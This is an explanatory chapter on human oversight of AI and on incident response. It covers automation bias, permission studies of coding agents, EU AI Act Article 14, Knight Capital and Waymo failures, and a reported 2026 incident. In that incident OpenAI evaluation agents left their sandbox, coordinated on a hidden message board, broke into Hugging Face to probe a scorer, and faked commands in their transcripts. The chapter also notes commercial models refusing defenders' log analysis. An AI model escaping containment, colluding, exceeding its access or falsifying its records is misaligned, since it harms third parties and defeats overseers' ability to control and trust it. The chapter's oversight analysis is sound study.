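In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea that a solution can make the problem worse. They apply it to the usual remedies of training, procedures, design and further automation. For instance, a hospital might add a line to the nurse's checklist after each missed error, until she spends her 30 seconds ticking boxes.

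Bainbridge's argument applies less to some AI systems than to others. The nurse may have information the booking agent lacks, such as a patient's fear of missing a follow-up, and confirming that two scans have different purposes is often easier than managing the whole calendar. Her position would be closer to the impossible task if the agent read the scans better than any radiologist and the hospital asked her to approve its diagnoses. In one respect, AI is harder to supervise than Bainbridge's machines, because engineers could write down the rules a plant controller was supposed to follow and a trained model has no comparable list.

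### Automation bias

Even an overseer who has the time and information may accept a system's answer without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Sterz and colleagues note that this is especially likely when the system works well, because it is rational for a busy person to turn to something else. When nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can grow into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

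In 1999 Skitka and colleagues tested the effect in a flight simulation. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports that participants with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to flag, while those without one missed 3%.

The aid could still have done more good than harm, because it also helps with the events it flags. If people respond correctly to every flagged event, but the aid overlooks 5% of events and people miss 41% of those, they miss about 2% of all events, which is better than the 3% they miss without the aid. If the aid overlooks 10%, they miss about 4%, which is worse. On these figures, the aid starts to do harm when it overlooks more than about 7% of events. The calculation leaves out cases where people follow a wrong recommendation from the aid, which would make the aid look worse.

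People can also become less critical over months of use. The same article describes a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers used the agents for longer, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Habit is a likely cause, but reviewers might also have learned which tasks to give the agents and so received better code.

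Some studies have found that people do catch an AI system's errors. Detecting errors is the second of three increasingly demanding aims that Gaube and colleagues distinguish. The first is taking over when the system fails, and the third is what they call synergy, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Critics cited by Sterz and colleagues say there is little evidence that anyone can achieve synergy reliably, and training overseers or showing them the system's confidence has had inconsistent effects.

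Changing the person's task can also help. In one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. The system acts on its own if the set holds only one answer, and a person chooses if there are several. For certain tasks this gave more accurate decisions than letting the person choose freely, probably because it saved human attention for cases where the system was unsure. It wouldn't help when the system was confidently wrong.

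### What users of coding agents approve

A coding agent writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asked by default for permission before each action. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. But many users had stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, 48% of active users of the command-line version had set up rules that allowed any or almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission requests.

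Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the response. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier reviews each action and blocks risky ones. Readers can use Anthropic's published counts to calculate how often the two checks overlapped.

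| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Simon Willison, who writes about AI tools, pointed out that auto mode still let 11% through. Having a person review the commands it allowed would have helped very little in this experiment, reducing the number missed from 116 to 110. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so some of the same commands seem to have been hard for both to recognise.

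Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, though testers who clicked through without reading may also have reached 50 requests more often, which would exaggerate the decline.

Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison. The testers worked in a test environment, and people might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. But dangerous commands probably come up less than once per session in ordinary use, which could make people less watchful. The article also doesn't report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands, so the 89% may partly reflect excessive caution.

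Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An action counted as serious if it caused damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The difference is consistent with the experiment but doesn't by itself show that auto mode prevented the damage. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans from 14 August and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

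People can supervise an agent by approving each action or by watching it work and stepping in. In its earlier study of autonomy, published in February, Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from the first approach to the second.

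The interpretation is plausible, but users don't always interrupt to stop a harmful action. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. People who had approved each action also had less need to interrupt. The figures therefore show that experienced users were still paying some attention, but they don't measure how many harmful actions those users stopped.

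Watching an agent also becomes harder as it works for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Like Bainbridge's operator at the start of a shift, a programmer who checks on the agent after 45 minutes needs time to find out what it has been doing. Claude stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the agent recognises its own uncertainty, but the user still has to catch the mistakes it makes with confidence.

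### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU has written many of these concerns into law. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
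- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure.

The developer must identify suitable measures and either build them in or explain them in the instructions. Each ability applies only "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances".

The list covers most of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose. Being able to override or stop the system gives a person causal power, and understanding the system gives epistemic access. Intentions are largely missing, since the law concerns what people do. The list also mixes specific items, such as a stop button, with broad ones, such as understanding a system's limitations. It omits understanding the input, although a nurse can't judge a cancellation without knowing which records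 the agent read. Knowing about automation bias also gives her little protection if she still has only 30 seconds.

Article 14 also doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. Technical standards may fill in some of the detail, but courts will have to decide what "effective" means if there is a dispute. The scope of the duty is also unclear. At the Dagstuhl seminar reported by Langer and colleagues, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg raised the exemption for systems that perform only a "preparatory task". A vendor might argue that its agent only prepares cancellations for the nurse, even if she approves every one.

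These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Hospitals could use the delay to find out whether their overseers can do the job.

### Legitimacy and blame

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policy documents from around the world and argued that people often can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. A rule requiring human oversight may then make a flawed system look acceptable. Suppose the hospital would refuse to buy an agent that wrongly cancels 1% of scans, but agrees once the vendor adds a nurse to approve each cancellation. If she stops 15% of the wrong cancellations, the error rate falls only to 0.85%, which is close to the rate the hospital would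 have refused.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, makes a related objection about blame. She calls the operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but here the human absorbs the blame and protects the technology. After a missed cancer, the hospital's log will contain the nurse's name and the time she clicked "approve", but it may not show that somebody else set the 30-second limit.

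The conditions for effective oversight suggest a fairer way to assign responsibility. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If the nurse had no realistic chance to learn why the second scan mattered, she wasn't responsible for preventing the error, whatever the log records. The manager who set the limit may have been responsible if he knew the risk and could have changed the limit. Legal responsibility follows different rules, so this argument wouldn't necessarily protect her in court.

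In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those with a meaningful choice. Such feelings could spare operators some undeserved guilt, but they could also lead operators to stop trying if they conclude that nothing they do will matter.

Green would require evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do it, and would make institutions responsible for providing that evidence. Sterz and colleagues are more optimistic and warn against rejecting oversight wholesale, but they don't want laws to rely on it without saying what makes it effective. A strict rule could keep a useful system out of service while researchers argue about the evidence, which would be a bad result if the existing human process was worse. The hospital can reduce that harm by letting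 the agent propose cancellations while staff continue to make every booking decision as before, then comparing the results.

Langer and colleagues suggest measuring how many wrong outputs overseers detect and override, and comparing designs for the task. The hospital could hide 29 known errors among the nurse's cases, and she would have to catch all of them to support a claim that she catches at least 90%. If she catches far fewer at 30 seconds per case, the hospital can give her more time, send her fewer cases or take away the agent's power to cancel scans.

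## How first responders contain a failure

When the nurse refuses a wrong cancellation, she protects one patient. The date fault that followed the records update affected several clinics at once, so she couldn't have contained it that way. A first responder had to do it. First responders often have to act before anyone can explain what went wrong.

### From the first alert to the review

Suppose the agent starts making wrong changes at 7:00 in the morning. The response might go like this.

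| Step | Question | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Is something wrong? | 8:30: a clinic reports that a patient has arrived for an appointment the agent had moved |
| Triage | How bad is it, and is it still happening? | 9:00: after calls from two more clinics, the responder sees that the agent made all the changes |
| Declaration | Should people drop other work for this? | 9:15: she declares an incident and takes command |
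| Containment | What will stop the harm soonest? | 9:30: she decides to withdraw the agent's permission to change bookings; this takes effect at 9:45 |
| Evidence preservation | What will disappear unless someone copies it? | Staff save the logs, the documents the agent read and the identifier of the installed checkpoint |
| Removal of the cause | Why did it happen? | An engineer finds the new date format and corrects the connection to the agent |
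| Recovery | What must be right before the agent restarts? | Staff restore the moved appointments, phone the patients and restart the agent in one clinic |
| Review | Why did nobody catch it sooner? | The hospital asks why it didn't know about the update and why nobody was watching the total number of changes |

The steps overlap in practice. NIST used to draw incident response as a circle that ended with a formal review, whose lessons fed into preparation for the next incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of NIST's guide, replaced the circle with a model of six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. When NIST published the previous version in 2012, incidents were fairly rare and responders usually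 finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and Nelson and colleagues want people to share lessons as soon as they learn them.

People can get the declaration wrong because they disagree about what an incident is. Nelson and colleagues use a legal definition, which covers violations of law or security policy and anything that actually or imminently endangers information or computer systems "without lawful authority". Every example they list involves an attacker. The hospital's agent had permission to move appointments, and nobody had attacked it. The security team might therefore reasonably leave the problem to the booking office, which might treat it as three separate complaints. The hospital should decide beforehand that wrong bookings in more than one clinic count as an incident, whatever the cause.

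Declaring an incident also settles who is in charge. The incident commander makes the decisions, while other people look for the cause, talk to the clinics and keep a timed record of what everyone does. The commander should leave the repair to someone else if she can, because a person absorbed in date formats can lose track of the patients. Having one commander also makes engineers less likely to make conflicting changes.

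Containment can destroy evidence. Restarting the agent might stop the wrong changes, but it would also erase whatever the agent held in memory. Withdrawing one permission stops the changes and leaves the rest of the agent as it was. The commander should accept the loss of evidence if there is no other quick way to protect patients.

### What AI changes

An engineer can usually reproduce a failure in ordinary software by running it again with the same input. A model may respond differently each time, and an agent's actions also depend on what it has already read. Suppose an agent mishandles a particular letter one time in 50. An engineer who replays the letter 20 times has about a 67% chance of seeing no failure. She would need about 150 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing one. After the repair, she would need about 150 more without a failure to have good evidence that it worked. She also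 needs the same checkpoint, instructions and documents for the replays, so saving them early matters more than it would for ordinary software.

The logs may be misleading too. An agent can write that it confirmed a new date with a patient when it sent no message. The responder should compare the agent's account with records the agent can't write to, such as the phone system's list of calls. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, responders to the Hugging Face intrusion had to sort through more than 17,000 events, mixed with the agents' monologues and with test code that looked like malicious software. SANS also says they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies.

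The hospital may also be running 50 copies of the agent, all with the same fault. Stopping only the copy that caused the first complaint would leave 49 running. The responder needs a control that affects every copy, such as the ability to revoke their shared permission to change bookings.

The repair may also take much longer. If the fault lies in what the model learned, the developer may have to retrain and retest it, since retraining can disrupt behaviour that was fine before. Printed lists will work for a morning but probably not for six weeks. Going back to an earlier checkpoint is faster, but it works only if a change in the model caused the fault. Here the records system changed, so the earlier checkpoint would probably misread the dates too.

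### The arithmetic of delay

If a failure does harm at a steady rate, the total harm is the rate multiplied by the time it takes people to stop it:

harm = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose the agent made 40 wrong changes an hour. The responder took two hours to detect the failure, 30 minutes to decide what to do and 15 minutes to do it, so the agent made 40 × 2.75, or 110, wrong changes. A switch that worked instantly would have reduced this to 100. If someone watching the total number of changes had detected the failure at 7:30, the agent would have made 50.

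Harm built up much faster at the financial company Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers of its order router, the system that sent orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work. That server still held code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg was originally able to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the shares and didn't retest the old code.

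On 1 August the eighth server kept sending trades for customers' orders long after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US market regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight had a chance to stop the failure before it cost anything. Between 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

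Senior staff at Knight quickly noticed large positions building up in an account when trading opened, but they couldn't tell what the positions were. The account mixed positions from several sources, and the monitoring screen lagged and didn't show the limits. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account but hadn't linked it to anything that could stop trading. By the end of the failure, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, which had built up at an average of almost $2.5 million per second.

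The technology team tried to find the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg there too, which made the failure worse. The older code was the dangerous part in this case, although undoing the latest change is often a sensible first response.

The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited the total to about $51 million, or perhaps less, because the failed repair probably raised the rate later. The estimate is rough because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares.

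### Who may stop the system

A Knight technician who disconnected the router at 9:35 would have cut off customers with no written rule to justify it. If the person on duty already has authority to stop the system, the time to decide can fall from half an hour to a minute. The post-mortem on Hugging Face that SANS describes recommends that every agent have a named human owner and that someone be authorized in advance to shut it down. The SANS writer co-wrote that post-mortem.

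A responder with this authority will sometimes stop a system that was working properly. Suppose suspending the agent's booking permission for an hour costs the hospital $1,000 in staff time, and a real fault would do $20,000 of harm in that hour. Stopping is worthwhile on average if the chance of a real fault is above 5%. At exactly 5%, 19 out of 20 stops would be unnecessary and the hospital would still break even. But if the responder's manager reprimands her for every false stop, she will wait until she is nearly certain, and the delay will harm patients when the fault is real.

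The hospital can also make mistaken stops less disruptive by letting responders suspend booking changes without switching off the whole agent. Responders will then hesitate less. It makes sense to let many people stop the agent but only the commander restart it, because a mistaken restart can do more damage than a mistaken stop.

Stopping helps only if the system has a safe stopped state, a condition it can stay in without doing further harm. The booking agent has one if it can still read the calendar while clerks make the changes. Knight's router had only a partial one, because disconnecting it would have stopped new trades but left Knight holding shares whose prices could move.

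Stopping a system is dangerous when people depend on it and nobody is ready to take over, as when a driverless car stops in traffic. If the hospital's agent also passed urgent test results to doctors, switching it off to protect the calendar could delay treatment. The responder needs to know before an incident which functions she can stop at once and which a person must take over first.

### Driverless taxis in San Francisco

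San Francisco's emergency services have dealt with stopped driverless cars for years. KUNC's *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* (2023) reports that some cars drove through emergency tape or blocked firehouse driveways, and that police smashed windows to disable others. The fire chief warned that a fire can double in size in one minute, so each minute of delay can do more harm than the last. By August 2023 the city knew of almost 600 unexpected stops, and the fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The companies didn't disclose their counts, so the true totals were probably higher.

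On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests at once that cars were left waiting in a backlog for answers, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

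A remote team can have spare capacity on a normal day but fall behind when one cause makes hundreds of cars ask for help at once. Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). To illustrate with invented request rates and handling times, suppose all 70 are working, each request takes 30 seconds and each car makes one request an hour. The operators can handle 8,400 requests an hour and receive 3,000. If the 829 cars in the blackout area each make ten requests an hour instead, the total rises to about 10,500, and after an hour a new request has to wait about 15 minutes.

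Waymo reported that the 829 cars had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, and that in 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator, describes how the stoppages affected emergency services. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance on its way to a call by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine heading to a working fire, though the city had already sent companies two messages telling them to avoid the area.

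A firefighter who meets a stopped taxi first tries to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, she asks the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone to move it remotely. If the company can't, it may release control so she can move the car herself. Each attempt takes time she could have spent on the emergency. The SFMTA counted at least four incidents in which first responders moved Waymos that evening. Waymo told KQED that it knew of two, in addition to 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved.

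Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to pull over and park. The city received the most reports about them between 6:00 and 8:00. Some of those reports may have described cars that had stalled earlier, but suspending the service clearly didn't get every car stopped safely. Stanford CIS, a centre for technology law, pointed out that some taxis were also blocking other taxis. Clearing a street could therefore require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote staff handle each car separately.

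The cars caused only a small part of the city's trouble that day. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours and identified three incidents in which Waymos had hindered it. Most of the extra emergency calls were unrelated to driverless cars, though the city acknowledges that it can't easily separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout. City staff were also too busy to record everything. The SFMTA is more concerned about a larger fleet or a larger disaster. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of frozen taxis after an earthquake, flood or fire.

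Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars and updated the fleet to handle unlit traffic signals more decisively. Training helps firefighters move a car faster, but it also makes it easier for the company to leave the job to them. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo agreed with city officials at a March 2026 hearing that there was too much reliance on first responders to remove its cars. Waymo's representatives couldn't say how many staff the company had added for surges.

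### Deadlines in law

California now requires autonomous vehicle companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency zone electronically, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that the state may restrict or suspend the permits of companies whose cars violate a closure. Companies must also report when their cars become immobilised, which could give the state a better count of these incidents than San Francisco had in 2023.

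The 30-second rule would help a dispatcher who waited 53 minutes, but the person who answers may still be unable to move the car. The order to leave depends on a working car and a working connection, and the December blackout also disrupted cellular networks. On 4 July 2026 crowds and heavy traffic trapped several Waymos until their batteries died, and tow trucks had to remove them. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) describes a bill that would introduce round-the-clock hotlines, emergency plans and electronic closures nationwide. The bill offered no extra money to train public safety agencies.

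That month the federal road-safety regulator also gave driverless-car companies until the end of July to explain how they would fix their cars' behaviour at emergency scenes. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), the regulator rejected the excuse that such scenes are "rare or extreme 'edge cases'". A city has emergencies every day, even if each one is unusual for a particular car.

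California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act require companies to report certain serious AI incidents to public authorities. Such a report usually comes too late to help the people affected, but it can help others later, because an authority that receives reports from several companies may recognise a shared fault that each company had attributed to chance. Aviation and healthcare use accident and near-miss reports in this way.

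### Finding the cause

A company can meet a reporting deadline without learning much from the incident. Ten months before its disaster, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data to generate real price quotes. It changed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for responding to earlier incidents only with changes designed to prevent the exact same problem from recurring, and for not asking why its controls had failed to limit the harm.

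METR's 2026 report on four AI companies documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of test environments or fabricating results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposes that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead those investigations, or at least review them closely.

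Investigators would first establish what happened, including which models and safeguards were involved, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it deceived people or colluded with other copies. They would also ask whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned repair would remove the cause. This last check would help the hospital's responder even with a date fault, because correcting one date format won't prevent another failure when the supplier changes something else.

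The investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. These tests can give stronger evidence of a cause than finding suspicious examples in the data, but they require more training, which could be very expensive for a large model. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

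The first investigation after the Hugging Face intrusion was the narrower kind. According to METR's statement, reposted by beSpacific (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and earlier incidents during training were outside their scope. They took no payment and received about 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning, which Redwood Research called an excellent precedent. The transcripts could show what the agents did and how they reasoned, but the researchers would also have needed the training records to explain how training had produced that behaviour.

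## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and entered Hugging Face's systems. The evaluation, ExploitGym, was meant to measure how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Its staff were therefore adversarial testers of a kind, although they meant the models to attack only practice targets. First responders at both companies dealt with the failure, at first without knowing that they were handling the same one. METR and Redwood Research later examined the evidence, much as auditors would.

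Run-time oversight was mostly missing. Mowshowitz's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* quotes TIME reporter Harry Booth, who wrote that OpenAI did not by default monitor the separate system on which it evaluates models. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it had used them mainly on coding work inside the company.

### What people at OpenAI knew

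Most of what outsiders know about the people involved comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What happened | Who knew | What people did about the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team notices both | OpenAI reports no stop |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious network activity | On-call responders trace it to ExploitGym and find the messages | They advise that the run need not stop |
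| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service | Incident leaders know about the takeover but not about the messages | OpenAI takes the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations | Leaders still don't know about the messages | New agents start work |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detects an intruder it can't identify; OpenAI is unaware | Hugging Face locks the agents out on 13 July |
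| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | OpenAI learns of it, but not of its own part in it | Agents remain active inside OpenAI |
| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI | Security staff see misbehaving agents but no link to Hugging Face | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence | Both | OpenAI blocks the evaluation from running at all |

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. In May, some agents that lacked a file they needed began leaving notes for one another in a shared service that supplied software to their sandboxes, and the notes grew into a message board. The team that noticed this in late May saw both behaviours that later made the intrusion possible. OpenAI doesn't identify the team in its report, or explain whom the team told and whether it could have halted the training.

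The on-call responders on 27 June knew more. They had connected the network activity to ExploitGym and seen that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other systems. OpenAI does not say why they advised letting the run continue. Perhaps they thought the hacking test was enough to explain an alert about hacking. If so, they gave too little weight to the fact that the agents were probing OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's word "advised" leaves unclear whether the responders could have stopped the run themselves or could only recommend that somebody else do it.

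A week later the agents' activity overloaded the shared service. On 5 July responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and preserved the service's storage, so somebody had the authority to shut it down. But the leaders of this response didn't know about the message board their colleagues had found on 27 June. OpenAI doesn't explain whether nobody passed the information on or whether the leaders never read a record of it.

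The leaders treated the problem as a software flaw. Their staff closed the route the agents had used, removed shared credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding the service erased the message board as a side effect. On 8 July, the day after the evaluations resumed, agents found a new way to exchange messages and a new way onto the internet.

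The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends. OpenAI doesn't say whether fewer or less experienced people were on duty, but an investigator would want to ask.

### Hugging Face's response

Most of the agents' activity against Hugging Face also took place on a weekend. About two thirds of the roughly 17,600 actions that the company reconstructed happened on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July, based on the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

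According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real security signals from everyday noise, and several of these signals together revealed the intrusion. Responders then revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that weekend alerts had been reaching people too slowly, though the disclosure doesn't describe such a delay.

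Hugging Face used AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruder had done. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first had refused because the log was full of real attack commands, and their safeguards couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, on its own computers, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company. It advises other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need one.

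Mowshowitz puts some of the blame on Hugging Face, because it had not applied to the programmes through which OpenAI and Anthropic give trusted users wider access. Membership would probably have saved time, but Hugging Face would still have had to send stolen credentials to an outside company, so a local model would have been useful anyway. He also points out that GLM-5.2 helped people understand the attack after it had succeeded, rather than repel it.

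Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but found no tampering with its public models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Its responders could lock the agents out of Hugging Face's systems, but they couldn't shut the agents down because they didn't know who was running them.

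### How the companies made the connection

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged an unusual use of credentials. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, as their colleagues had done in June, and this time they stopped the runs. Agents were still gaining access to more of OpenAI's systems nearly five hours after the alert.

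On 20 July, nine days after the agents first compromised Hugging Face's production systems, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion into its systems. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible by asking for this help.

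Containment took longer still. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of models mainly responsible. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family that had still been in light use, which shows why responders need a complete list of a model's copies.

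Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's collaboration, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A week later he asked OpenAI to publish complete records of the agents' activity and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for work on defences, Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. When Jacobs wrote, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either. Complete records would let outsiders check OpenAI's account, but they would also contain attacks that other people could copy.

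### What METR and Redwood found

The three researchers from METR and Redwood took no payment for their six days at OpenAI, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the work grew from the two days originally planned. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

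The extra days allowed the researchers to correct at least one misunderstanding. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a name that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in a joint project. On their last visit they learned that it usually referred to a single agent, which had been assigning work to hundreds of others.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The design of the test contributed to the failure, because many agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. By OpenAI's count, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among those.

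The agents had already found a shortcut to the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed without breaking into anything. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for ready-made solutions. If METR is right, keeping solutions off the internet would not have removed their main motive for the attack.

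The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and then took part. They made little effort to hide this reasoning, so an overseer who read it would have had plenty of warning. Their records of what they did are less reliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had faked. The researchers found only small tests among the faked commands, but couldn't rule out subtler fakes.

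### The limits of the investigation

Three people couldn't read transcripts of this length, so they had AI analysts do most of the reading. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the intrusion. They missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One analyst didn't make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly deceptive. METR didn't notice the analysts deliberately lying, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had. It also judged that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without them.

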